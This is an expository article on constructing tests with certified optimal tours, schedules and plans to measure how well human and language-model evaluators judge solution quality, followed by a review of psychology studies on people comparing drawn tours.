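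Computers find such bounds by *linear programming*, a fast method for minimising a total under rules that are also simple sums. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes the set-up. The program gives each connection a value between 0 (unused) and 1 (used). The values at each stop must add up to 2, and those on the connections leading out of any group of stops must add up to at least 2. Every tour satisfies these rules, so the lowest total length they allow is a lower bound. However, the program may reach this total by giving some connections fractional values, such as one half. It then looks for further rules, called cuts, that exclude these fractional solutions and raise the bound.

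When cuts no longer help much, the program *branches*. Suppose the best known tour is 100 km long, all distances are whole kilometres, and the lower bound is 97 km. The program picks one connection and treats the tours that use it and the tours that don't as two separate problems. If the lower bounds for these are 99.2 km and 101 km, the 100 km tour is optimal, because a tour whose length is a whole number of kilometres and at least 99.2 km must be at least 100 km long. If one bound is only 98 km, the program splits that problem again.

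### Concorde and the 85,900-city tour

The best-known program of this kind is Concorde, which is publicly available. Tours are an excellent choice for a test because the optimum is easy to prove for any tour small enough for a person to follow. According to the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*, researchers there took 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer to find the shortest route over 383 Korean mountains and prove it optimal. Testers can also use ready-made instances, such as one with 29 cities and a proved optimum of 27,603 from a University of Waterloo collection based on real countries. If they generate their own, they can control the size and avoid instances that a language model may have seen in training. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, generating networks of different sizes and computing exact solutions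 for them.

Much larger tours can be proved optimal, but the proofs take a lot of computation. The largest instance in TSPLIB, a standard collection of challenge problems, comes from chip design and has 85,900 points. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof that its shortest tour is 142,382,641 units long. A search program that can't guarantee optimality had already found a tour of this length. Before any branching, the lower bound was only about 963 units shorter, or 0.0007%. The whole computation still took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

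Applegate and colleagues published a certificate so that others could check the result without repeating the original computation. It contains the tour, the cuts, the tree of branches and the numbers that prove a lower bound for each final branch. A separate program of 6,646 lines confirms that the cuts hold for every tour and that each bound is above 142,382,640. Because all distances are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641. The check took about 569 hours on one computer, nearly all of it spent on 826 unusual cuts.

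In 2025, the Waterloo researchers proved the optimum for a walking tour of 81,998 South Korean bars. A search program found the optimal tour within days, but proving it optimal took about two more months. The optimum is still unproved for the world tour, an instance made up of places all over the globe. Its best known tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum, according to the University of Waterloo.

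All these proofs apply to the distances in the program's table, which may be rounded. In *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem* (1954), Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson used an early form of the method to prove by hand that a tour of US cities was optimal. They warned that a tour could be optimal for the rounded distances but not for the original mileage. If an evaluator judges tours from a map, two tours of nearly equal length could therefore have the wrong labels. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out pairs of tours whose lengths differ by less than the possible rounding error.

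### Job shops

Schedules are harder to prove optimal than tours of similar size. In 1963, Fisher and Thompson published a job-shop instance with ten jobs and ten machines, and its optimum remained unproved for 25 years (Smith, 2023, *Note from the Editor*). Carlier and Pinson (1989), in *An Algorithm for Solving the Job-Shop Problem*, proved that the optimal finishing time is 930 by branching, with lower bounds based on one machine at a time.

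David Applegate and William Cook then solved the same instance with a simple rule for choosing where to branch. For each possible split, their program computed the lower bounds of both halves and chose the split whose weaker bound was highest. This rule later developed into the one Concorde uses for tours.

Constraint solvers now prove in less than a minute that 930 is optimal. A *constraint solver* keeps a range of possible starting times for each task and removes the times that the rules exclude. It can obtain a lower bound by setting a deadline and checking whether any schedule meets it. If none does, the solver tries a later deadline. In Google's three-job example, it would find that no schedule meets a deadline of 10 and then find one that meets a deadline of 11.

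Coupvent des Graviers, Kobrosly and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Lower and Upper Bounds for the Job-Shop Scheduling Problem Test Instances*, applied Google's solver to instances that were still open. They settled ta33, an instance with 30 jobs and 15 machines, by raising its lower bound from 1790 to 1791, which matches the finishing time of the best known schedule. They caution that their lower bounds are not formal proofs, because the solver could contain a programming error. The new schedules avoid this problem because a simple program can check them. Optima that two different solvers agree on are therefore safer to use in a test.

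### Benchmarks that are only probably optimal

The best result from several runs of a good search program is often optimal, but not always. Some experiments on people have used such results, calling them "putatively optimal", to avoid the effort of proving an optimum. For one instance tracked by the University of Waterloo, the best of ten runs of a leading search program in 2002 was a tour of length 22,339. Another program found a tour of length 22,338 the following year, and Concorde proved it optimal in 2017. If a test had used the 2002 tour as its benchmark, an evaluator who correctly said that a shorter tour existed would have been marked wrong.

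This error was tiny and would hardly affect a comparison with a tour that is 5% longer. It matters most for verdicts on a single solution, where a difference of even one unit can change the right answer. The same risk exists for schedules. The best known schedule for an instance called ta45 finished at 2000 until Coupvent des Graviers and colleagues found one that finishes at 1997, which matches the lower bound.

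A published optimum can also be too low. ScheduleOpt's *JSPLib*, a catalogue of job-shop instances, reports that several sources list a schedule of length 665 for the instance abz8. The thesis they cite gives 667, and a solver has since proved that no schedule is shorter. The 665 was probably a typing mistake. A test that relied on it would treat even the optimal schedule as suboptimal. Testers can guard against this by requiring a solution with the stated cost as well as a lower bound.

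### Tests made only of solvable instances

If researchers keep only the instances their solver solved to proven optimality, the test may not represent the problem as a whole. ScheduleOpt lists 332 standard job-shop instances. Solvers have proved the optimum for 168 within a minute and for another 64 with more time. The remaining 100 are still open.

Some instances remain open even though larger ones have been solved. In one well-known collection, solvers have proved the optimum for all ten instances with 100 jobs and 20 machines, nine of them in under a minute, but for only one of the ten with 30 jobs and 20 machines. Another collection has two halves with the same range of sizes. Solvers have proved the optimum for 34 of the 40 instances in the first half and one of the 40 in the second.

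Having many jobs can make the proof easier, probably because the busiest machine then nearly always has something to do. That machine's total workload is a lower bound on the schedule's length, and a schedule that keeps the machine running throughout can match it. If a test consists mostly of such instances, an evaluator can do well just by checking whether the busiest machine is ever idle. In Google's three-job example, the same check gives the wrong answer.

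Planning tests can have a similar bias. A\* finishes sooner when the LM-cut estimate is close to the true cost, as it is for the truck with room for both packages. A strict time limit therefore tends to remove tasks like the one-package delivery, where the truck has to retrace its route. This is much less of a problem for tours, because Concorde can solve almost any instance of the size an evaluator is likely to see.

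Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing the instances before they run the solver and reporting how many it finished. They can keep the unfinished instances, because they need a matching lower bound only to call a solution optimal. For example, the optimal cost of the instance ta30 is unknown, but the best known schedule finishes at 1584 and the lower bound is 1562. A schedule that finishes at 1650 is therefore suboptimal, with a cost gap between 4.2% and 5.6%.

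## Building the comparisons and scoring the answers

A solver that proves the optimal cost of an instance usually also supplies an optimal solution. For a pairwise comparison, the tester needs a second valid solution that costs more. Such solutions are easy to produce, but every method leaves recognizable patterns in them, and an evaluator may pick the better solution by noticing these patterns instead of judging the cost.

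### Costlier plans

The simplest method is *padding*, which means adding harmless actions to an optimal plan. In the delivery, the driver could load package 1, unload it at A and reload it, for a total of eight actions. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) asks language models whether an action in a plan is unnecessary, and *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) asks them to write out the plan without it. To build the harder questions, the researchers look for one action, or two consecutive actions, that a valid plan would still work without. If they find none, they insert a harmless action or pair.

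If every action has a positive cost, a plan with a removable action can't be optimal, so the label "suboptimal" is certain. But the removable action also makes the plan easy to recognize as suboptimal. If a driver loads, unloads and reloads the same package, an evaluator can reject the plan without considering other ways of making the delivery. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the ACPBench Hard questions to eleven open-weight models. Removing unnecessary actions was the easiest of the eight tasks, and they call it "near-trivial".

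A top-k planner produces plans that are less artificial, because it lists the optimal plans and then continues with the next cheapest. For the delivery, the four optimal plans come first, followed by 16 plans with seven actions. Eight of these are optimal plans padded with a needless final drive to A or D. In the other eight, the truck takes a detour through a stop where nothing happens, going either from D to A by way of B or from A to B by way of D. The two-trip plan is more interesting because every action in it contributes to the delivery, but it only appears among the plans with eight actions, along with many that contain pointless drives.

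*Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) describes several ways to shorten such lists. *Unordered* planning lets one plan stand for all others with the same actions in a different order. *Subset* planning may leave out a plan if the list includes another plan that uses only some of the same actions. *Loopless* planning leaves out plans that return to an earlier state. For the delivery, the subset version would remove the eight plans with a needless last drive and keep the eight detours. The loopless version would remove none of the 16, because even a needless drive leads to a state that hasn't occurred before.

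Satisficing planners are another source of plans. According to *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024), their plans often contain redundant actions, including pairs in which one action reverses the other. A tester can remove these first with action elimination, so that any remaining waste lies in the plan's general approach. An evaluator could still rely on a subtler cue. In Blocksworld, a plan that starts by putting every block on the table is usually wasteful, so an evaluator could do well by rejecting all such plans, failing only on instances where the towers have to come down anyway.

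### Costlier tours

For tours, a *construction heuristic* quickly builds a valid solution by following a simple rule. The nearest-neighbour rule always goes to the closest town not yet visited. Suppose four towns lie on a straight road at kilometres 0, 2, 3 and 7, and the tour starts at 2. Under this rule, the tour goes to 3, then 0, then 7, and back to 2, which takes 16 km. A tour that goes from one end of the road to the other and back takes 14 km. Nearest-neighbour tours tend to skip towns and return for them later, so they can be recognised by long legs near the end.

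The rule sometimes gives an optimal tour, however. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, applied it to 150 random instances with four to nine cities, and 30.7% of the tours were optimal. A tester who assumed the rule's tour was always worse would have mislabelled almost a third of the pairs.

An *insertion heuristic* starts with a small loop and adds one town at a time, wherever it lengthens the loop least. This avoids most of the long final legs, but towns added early may end up in an inefficient order. Both kinds of tour can also cross themselves. If distances are measured in straight lines on a map, a crossing shows that a shorter tour exists, as with the two diagonals of the rectangle. An evaluator can therefore reject a tour that crosses itself without comparing any lengths.

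Local search removes this cue. If the tester runs 2-opt from a random starting tour until no swap shortens it, the resulting tour has no crossings. It may still be longer than the optimum, and the evaluator then has to compare the overall routes. Different starting tours lead to different local optima, so one instance can supply several candidates. Their cost gaps are usually small because the search has corrected the obvious faults.

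### AI models' own solutions

For testing whether someone could supervise a particular AI model, that model's own solutions are the most relevant. Models can also produce enough valid but suboptimal solutions to be useful. In Kang's test, the best model wrote valid plans for 85% of solvable workflow problems and optimal plans for 69%, so for about one problem in six its plan was valid but longer than necessary.

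A stronger system may supply only answers that are close to the optimum. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a route planner that combines language models with code templates. On the route-planning templates, its correct routes had an average error of at most 2.21% relative to an exact solver's optima. Its rival LLMAP returns the first itinerary that meets the requirements and doesn't look for the best one. On 1,000 queries, CRAFT's route ranked first at least 695 times with every language model tested, and LLMAP's at most 279 times. A tester who wants larger gaps could use a planner like LLMAP.

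Some AI solutions cost more than necessary but contain no visible waste. *COMPASS* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone, for which the AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, searched only two arbitrary dates. Every booking in the resulting itinerary may be necessary, but the trip costs more than it would have on other dates that the agent never tried.

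The cues in AI solutions are mostly stylistic, such as wording, layout and step names. They matter especially when the evaluator is a language model, because such judges tend to favor their own output, as Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgeArena*. A program can rewrite all solutions in one format and start every tour at the same town. Better still, the tester can take both solutions from the same source, for example two local optima of different lengths, so that the source gives no hint about which is better.

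### Counting lines

Even with all these traces removed, an evaluator may be able to calculate the cost by adding up a tour's listed distances or, if every action costs 1, by counting the lines of a plan. For example, if someone turned Kang's workflow plans into pairwise comparisons, a program that only counts lines would get every pair right.

This is the main trap in building such tests, and there are several ways around it, each of which changes what the test measures.

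**Unequal action costs.** Suppose the direct road from D to A costs 10, every other drive costs 3, and each loading or unloading costs 1. The six-action delivery plan then costs 17, while the seven-action plan that reaches A by way of B costs 13, so counting actions gives the wrong answer. The longer plan must have the lower cost in about half of the pairs, or choosing the shorter plan will still beat chance. If the action costs are given, the evaluator can add them up, so this version tests careful arithmetic.

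The tester can leave out the costs of the two solutions. Two tours can be shown on a map without distances, so that a person has to judge their lengths by eye. For a job shop, the tester can give the order in which each machine takes the jobs but not the starting times. In the three-job example, machine 1 takes the jobs in the order 2, 0, 1 in the better schedule and 2, 1, 0 in the worse one. To find out which schedule finishes first, the evaluator has to work through the delays on all three machines. This tests whether it can follow the consequences of a solution, but doesn't require it to look for other solutions.

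To compare two opening moves, the evaluator sees a situation and two possible next actions, and says which one leads to the lower-cost complete solution. It sees neither solution, so it can't add up their costs. Suppose the truck is at A with package 1 on board, and the best plan needs four more actions. If the driver loads package 2, three remain. If the driver leaves for B instead, five remain, because the truck has to come back for package 2.

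The "next action" task in ACPBench Hard works on this principle, except that the model has to name an action itself. Kokel and colleagues mark the answer correct if the optimal remaining cost falls by exactly 1, or by the cost of the action if actions have different costs. The tester needs an optimal planner for the state after each move and has to discard ties, such as the choice between loading package 1 or package 2 first. This format tests foresight, and Huang and colleagues found the task harder than removing unnecessary actions. Simple habits can still help, however, and an evaluator that always prefers to load everything before leaving would do well on deliveries.

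**Single-solution verdicts.** An evaluator shown only one solution can't judge it by counting lines unless it knows how many the task requires. It needs a witness or a lower bound. A tester can ask for the witness along with the verdict, so that a lucky "no" isn't mistaken for insight. Optimal and suboptimal solutions should again come from the same source. The nearest-neighbour rule works well for this because it produced optimal tours for 46 of Duchnowski and colleagues' 150 instances and longer ones for the other 104.

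**Code allowed or forbidden.** A language model that can run code may write a program to add up the distances or even find the shortest tour. Duchnowski and colleagues measured how much this helps when a model has to solve the problem itself. On tour problems presented in textbook form, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found the optimum for 31% to 37% of instances without code, depending on the instructions. It found the optimum for 86% when it wrote code for a commercial solver.

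They then presented the same instances as everyday problems, such as seating diplomats around a table to minimise tension between neighbours. GPT-4o's score with code fell by 37 percentage points on average, although the solver was as good as before. When code is allowed, such a test mainly measures whether the model recognises the problem and sets it up correctly. Results without code are more informative about tasks whose cost no program can compute, so it is best to report results with and without code separately.

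### Accuracy and consistency

For pairwise comparisons, the basic score is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the lower-cost solution. Random guessing gives 50% on average. If the evaluator may declare a tie, the tester can count each tie as half right, which matches the average score from guessing.

The order of the two solutions also matters, because language models may favor whichever comes first or second. If the better solution always came first, an evaluator that always chose the first would score 100%. Randomising the order brings that evaluator down to 50%, but it doesn't reveal the habit. For this, the tester has to present each pair in both orders. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 pairs twice:

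| Answers in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| right both times | 40 |
| wrong both times | 10 |
| a different solution each time | 50 |

Its accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Its *consistency*, the share of pairs for which it chose the same solution in both orders, is 50%. When it was consistent, it was right 80% of the time. On the other 50 pairs, it could have been guessing or favoring one position, and the tester can tell which by counting how often it chose the solution shown first.

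Lushtaku and colleagues support this double presentation in their software for testing language-model judges. By default, the judge also gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference into a probability:

probability that B is better = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 65%. The percentage partly shows how strongly the judge prefers an answer, which a bare "A" or "B" would not show.

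### False acceptance

When judging a single solution, an evaluator can err by accepting a suboptimal one or rejecting an optimal one. Accepting a suboptimal solution is usually worse for oversight, because the waste goes unnoticed. Suppose an evaluator accepts 48 of 50 optimal tours and 30 of 50 suboptimal ones. It is right in 68 of 100 cases, but its *false-acceptance rate* is 60%.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix. If 90 of the 100 tours were optimal, the same evaluator would be right about 90% of the time, and so would one that accepted everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

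kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance level is the agreement that would result if the evaluator gave its answers at random, in the same proportions. For an evaluator that accepts everything, the chance level equals the observed agreement of 90%, so kappa is 0. A perfect evaluator gets 1. Kappa still combines both kinds of error, so the false-acceptance rate should appear next to it.

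### Rankings and the cost of a bad choice

An evaluator may also have to rank several solutions. *Kendall's tau*, a measure of rank correlation, is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose four tours are 100, 101, 110 and 130 km long, and 100 km is optimal. An evaluator that swaps the two shortest tours gets five of the six pairs right, for a tau of 0.67. An evaluator that swaps the two longest gets the same score, even though it correctly ranks the optimal tour first.

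An evaluator whose job is to choose a tour should be scored on *excess cost*, the cost gap of the solution it chooses. Choosing the 101 km tour wastes 1%, while choosing the 130 km tour wastes 30%. A score that only records whether the evaluator found the best tour treats these mistakes as equal. Random choice would waste 10.25% on average. A perfect choice would avoid all 10.25 points of that waste, and choosing the 101 km tour would avoid 9.25 of them, or 90%. This share is called *recovery*. It is 0% for an evaluator that matches random choice and negative for one that does worse.

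Rank correlation can also be very imprecise when there are few items to rank. Lushtaku and colleagues compared language-model judges with human preferences among 20 AI models. The judge with the best value for money had a rank correlation of 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.91. Its kappa for individual answers was 0.17, with a narrower interval from 0.14 to 0.20. For tours and plans, it is therefore better to compute tau within each instance and average it over many instances.

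### A judge that agrees overall but chooses badly

Correlating an evaluator's scores for all the solutions with their true costs can be badly misleading. Suppose a test contains two tours through 10 towns, 300 and 315 km long, and two through 50 towns, 800 and 840 km long. An evaluator that scores tours only by their number of towns gives both small tours one score and both large tours another. The correlation between its scores and the true lengths is above 0.99, even though the scores don't show which tour is shorter in either pair.

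*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder form of this with real questions from chatbot users. In *best-of-N selection*, a system produces N answers to one prompt, a judge scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with stored quality ratings.

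| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| correlation across all answers | 0.47 |
| correlation within each prompt | 0.27 |
| pairs of answers with equal scores | 67% |
| how often the judge chose the best answer | 31.6% |
| recovery | 21.0% |

Choosing at random would find the best of four answers about 25% of the time, so the judge was only slightly better than chance. Its overall correlation came largely from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variation in its scores and 81% in the reference ratings. Some prompts led to worse answers overall, and the judge's scores reflected this, but that didn't help in choosing among the answers to a single prompt.

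Frequent ties made the results worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so it often gave two answers the same score, and the choice between them was random. Landesberg therefore had it compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the scores had tied but one answer was better, direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect.

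The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which raised the recovery figures. In a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring the answers one by one. Landesberg also rounded the scores to 20 values, found no change, and concluded that coarse scores were not the whole problem. But the judge already used only about 20 values, so the rounding could hardly have changed anything.

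The severity of this weakness varies among judges. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 reached a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and a recovery of 69.4%. All five judges in that comparison did worse within prompts than overall. The reference ratings also measure quality imperfectly, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the ratings. Tests with a certified optimum avoid this uncertainty, but they still need to score choosing between answers to the same instance separately from telling instances apart.

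### How many pairs a test needs

A small test can't distinguish a weak evaluator from one that guesses. Suppose the true pairwise accuracy is p. To detect that it differs from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success (the *power* of the test), the number of pairs must be about

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

The factor 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84 sets the power. For p = 0.55, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.418, or 1.398. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 780.

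| True accuracy | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |

With 780 pairs, an evaluator has to get at least 53.5% right before the tester can rule out guessing. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 55% will reach that score in four tests out of five. With 1,050 pairs, the power rises to about 90% and the margin of error is about 3 points, because 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,050) = 0.030. A measured accuracy of 55% would then mean a true accuracy of roughly 52% to 58%.

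These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Showing the same pair in both orders doesn't make two independent pairs, and ten pairs from one instance provide less information than ten from different instances, because one confusing map can spoil all ten. To account for this, Landesberg calculated the margins of error by resampling whole prompts, keeping all the answers to a prompt together. A tester can resample whole instances in the same way.

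### Varying size and gap separately

Pairwise accuracy depends heavily on how much the two solutions differ in quality. In Landesberg's direct comparisons, GPT-5 was right 66.3% of the time when the difference was small and 94.1% when it was large. A tester can therefore raise the average by including more easy pairs. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main experiment, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at choosing among similar answers.

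Most ways of producing costlier solutions also change the gap as instances grow, which is a problem when a test is meant to show how accuracy changes with size. Adding two needless actions to a plan with an optimal cost of 6 creates a gap of 33%, but adding them to a plan with an optimal cost of 50 creates a gap of only 4%. Accuracy might then fall on larger instances just because the gaps are smaller. With a satisficing planner, the gap can instead grow with size. LAMA's Blocksworld plans in Bohnet and colleagues' test were further from the optimum on larger instances, so an evaluator could seem to improve as the problems grew.

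To separate the two effects, the tester can produce many candidates for each instance and select those closest to fixed gaps, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, at every size. Very small instances don't have all these gaps. If each action costs 1 and the optimal cost is 6, the smallest possible gap is 17%, and the four-town rectangle has only gaps of 14% and 29%. The grid therefore has to start at a size where all the chosen gaps exist.

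Size also needs a careful definition. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) used 50 planning tasks with optimal plans of 2 to 63 actions and describes plan length as a poor measure of difficulty. Long plans in Gripper, a domain where a robot carries balls between rooms, repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can involve goals that interfere with each other. Huang and colleagues found that questions with longer plans were somewhat easier on one of the two abilities they identified. Testers should therefore vary size within one domain, by adding towns, jobs or packages, rather than mix short plans from one domain with long plans from another.

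Testing every combination of size and gap takes many more pairs. Five sizes and three gaps make 15 combinations, so a test with 1,050 pairs has only 70 for each, and the accuracy measured for each combination has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Detecting an accuracy of 55% in every combination would take about 11,700 pairs. That is feasible for a language model but hardly for a human volunteer, so studies of people need many participants, fewer combinations or a single curve fitted to all the answers.

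## How well people pick the shortest tour

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people judge drawn tours with no distances marked. People's average ratings closely track how much longer a tour is than the shortest possible one, but people are often wrong when asked to pick the shortest of several tours.

### Ratings of good and bad tours

In 1999, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle showed people 30 tours, five for each of six layouts of ten cities, and asked how good each looked as a figure, from 1 (good) to 5 (poor). In each layout, one tour was optimal and the others were 11–18%, 21–28%, 32–37% and 41–47% longer. The optimal tours received the best average ratings, and ratings worsened steadily as the gap from the optimal length grew.

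Participants in this experiment were not asked about length. In another experiment in the series, people saw one tour at a time and said whether it was optimal. Their accuracy depended on how much longer the tour was than the optimal one, but also on the drawing's orientation. Rotating a drawing doesn't change the tour's length, so something other than length must also have influenced their answers.

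The longer tours may also have looked worse for other reasons. Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *The aesthetic appeal of minimal structures*, point out that some of them may have crossed themselves, and that the layouts differed in symmetry. They ran a stricter version with 162 tours through 25 cities, none with crossings, and varied three things independently:

- the cost gap, which was 0–5%, 10–15% or 20–25%
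- the number of cities inside the *convex hull*, the outline that a rubber band would make if someone stretched it around all the cities
- the number of cities that the tour connected to their nearest neighbour

People rated the "aesthetic appeal" of each tour from 0 to 5, and the gap mattered far more than the other two factors. In the manuscript version of the paper, the predictions of a model that used only the gap and the convex hull had a correlation of 0.94 with the average ratings. Given the data, the model was about 2.4 times less likely without the hull and more than 100 times less likely without the gap.

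The gaps are approximate because Vickers and colleagues measured them from the best tour a search program had found, which had not been proved optimal. The correlation is based on only 27 averages, one for each combination of the three factors, and each average covers six tours and all the participants. It is therefore weak evidence of how reliably one person rates one tour. According to MacGregor's *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours* (2017), the published version deals mainly with differences between individuals, which were not easy to generalise about.

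Attractive tours are not always short. Vickers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one group drew the most attractive path through a set of dots and another drew the shortest. Many of the paths were similar and some were identical, but a few people in the first group drew much longer paths, apparently because they were aiming for symmetry or a spiral.

### Picking the best of four

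*Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem* (Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of choice. The researchers recruited 120 people through email and social media for an online experiment. In each trial, people saw four tours through the same random cities and clicked on the one they thought was shortest. The tours came from the nearest-neighbour rule and three insertion heuristics, and appeared in random positions on the screen. Each person was meant to do 50 trials, ten each with 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 cities, as quickly as possible without sacrificing quality. The reported statistics imply that the analysis covered about 4,230 trials rather than the full 6,000.

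People picked the shortest of four tours 47% of the time (95% confidence interval 43% to 51%). Guessing would give 25%. Someone who always ruled out two tours for obvious faults and guessed between the other two would score 50%, so 47% doesn't require much skill at comparing lengths. Someone who recognised the best tour in 29% of trials and guessed in the rest would score 47%. With only two tours to choose from, the same recognition rate would give a score of about 65%.

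None of the four tours was certified as optimal, and in many trials all of them were probably suboptimal. The experiment therefore measured how well people pick the best of four candidates, not whether they can recognise an optimal tour. Kyritsis and colleagues suggest that people may have done badly because all the candidates were too poor for any to stand out.

The drawings contained enough information to do better. Kyritsis and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on three visible features of each tour: the number of crossings, the area enclosed and how much the legs vary in length. They measured each feature relative to the other three tours in the trial. On new cases, the classifier labelled 373 tours as the shortest of their four and was right about 358 of them, or 96% (the abstract gives 97%).

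Comparing this 96% with people's 47% exaggerates the difference, however. The classifier was tested on 846 cases, exactly a fifth of 4,230, and 46% of them were the shortest of their four, almost the same as people's success rate. The cases were therefore probably the tours that people had clicked on, one from each trial. If so, the classifier only had to judge whether a single tour was the shortest, not pick the shortest of four. Labelling every tour "not the shortest" would have been right in 54% of cases. The classifier was right in 94%, which is still impressive for a method that was not given the tours' lengths.

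People evidently used these features much less consistently. Area, crossings and the actual length together explained only about 14% of the variation in their choices.

The effect of problem size is uncertain. In a standard test, the success rate differed among the five sizes by more than chance would explain, but the effect was small. A Bayesian analysis gave a Bayes factor of 1.19, close to the value of 1 that means no evidence either way. Kyritsis and colleagues also did not hold the cost gaps constant across sizes, so even a clear difference could have come from the gaps rather than from problem size.

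### Crossings and enclosed area

To find out which features people rely on, MacGregor showed them pairs of tours through the same cities that differed in length by less than 2%. One tour in each pair was rotated to hide that the cities were the same. In the first experiment, 20 volunteers had ten seconds per pair to say which tour was shorter. When only one tour had a crossing, they judged it to be the longer one in 66% of cases, although it was nearly always slightly shorter. Fifteen of the 20 mentioned crossings when MacGregor asked how they had decided.

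Another 20 volunteers then judged tours with different numbers of crossings, followed by tours without crossings that enclosed different areas:

| Pair | Tour that people judged shorter |
|---|---|
| no crossing or one crossing | no crossing, 67% |
| no crossing or several crossings | no crossing, 71% |
| one crossing or several crossings | one crossing, 46% |
| smaller or larger area | smaller area, 66% |

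In the first two rows, the tour with crossings was always the shorter one, but people chose it only 33% and 29% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single crossing was enough to put them off, and further crossings made no clear difference.

Checking for crossings is a sensible way to judge a single tour, because a tour that crosses itself on a flat map isn't optimal. But a crossing doesn't show that the other tour in a pair is shorter. A tour without crossings can still take long detours, as the ones in these pairs did, so an evaluator who compares tours by checking for crossings will make systematic mistakes.

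The evidence on area is less clear. MacGregor's volunteers tended to call the tour with the smaller area shorter, whereas people in Kyritsis and colleagues' experiment tended to choose tours with larger areas. But Kyritsis and colleagues measured area differently. They left out regions that a tour enclosed by crossing back into its own interior, so a tangled tour counted as having a small area. Their tours also differed in length, and the shorter ones generally had larger areas by this measure. People may simply have been avoiding tangles. Ten people whom Kyritsis and colleagues asked about tours with these interior crossings described the tours as "messy" and "looping".

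Kyritsis and colleagues also compare their 47% with success rates of 66% and 91% that they attribute to MacGregor, and conclude that earlier results were more optimistic. The 66% is how often participants judged the tour with a crossing to be longer, which was usually a mistake. The 91% comes from a separate task in which participants judged which tour had the smaller area. Neither figure measures how often people picked the shorter tour, so the adjusted estimate of 54% that Kyritsis and colleagues calculated by combining these figures with their own has no sound basis.

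### Why ratings look better than choices

Averaging explains much of the difference between the ratings and the choices. If each person has a 60% chance of picking the shorter of two tours, and people make their mistakes independently, the majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time. Average ratings can likewise follow the cost gap closely even if individual ratings are poor.

Averaging people's judgments doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake. With MacGregor's crossed tours, a larger group would have been even more likely to choose the wrong one. Vickers and colleagues excluded crossings, so this mistake could not distort their averages. A panel of reviewers is less useful if they all rely on the same misleading cue.

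The studies also differed in the gaps between tour lengths. In the 1999 ratings, every suboptimal tour was at least 11% longer than the optimum. Vickers and colleagues left at least five percentage points between their groups. MacGregor kept the differences below 2%, deliberately making them too small to see. Kyritsis and colleagues took whatever lengths the heuristics produced, so in some of their trials the two shortest tours may have been nearly equal.

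Without the excess cost of people's choices, 47% is compatible with choices that waste very little and with choices that waste a lot.

### Drawing a short tour

People often draw the shortest tour through a small set of cities, or one very close to it. *Indentations and Starting Points in Traveling Sales Tour Problems* (MacGregor, 2012) reports an experiment in which 20 volunteers drew tours through ten cities by clicking on them in order. Some layouts had two different tours that were both optimal or within 0.25% of the optimal length. People drew 112 tours on these layouts, and 54% matched one of the two. People also rarely draw tours that cross themselves. In results that MacGregor cites, only 6% of 1,826 tours did.

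Larger problems don't slow people down much. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) tested problems with 10 to 120 cities and found that the average time grew roughly in proportion to the number of cities. The number of possible tours grows vastly faster, so people can compare at most a tiny share of them. They seem to rely largely on vision. *Perceptual or Analytical Processing?* (Van Rooij, Schactman and colleagues, 2006) compared 7-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults, and concluded that perception alone is enough to draw good tours, although adults seem to improve on it by reasoning.

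Drawing a short tour is easier than picking the shortest one, partly because a person can draw it through many small decisions, such as finishing one cluster of cities before going to the next, without working out the total length. The usual scoring is also less strict for drawing, since a drawn tour 3% longer than the best counts as a good result, while picking a tour 3% longer than the best counts as an error.

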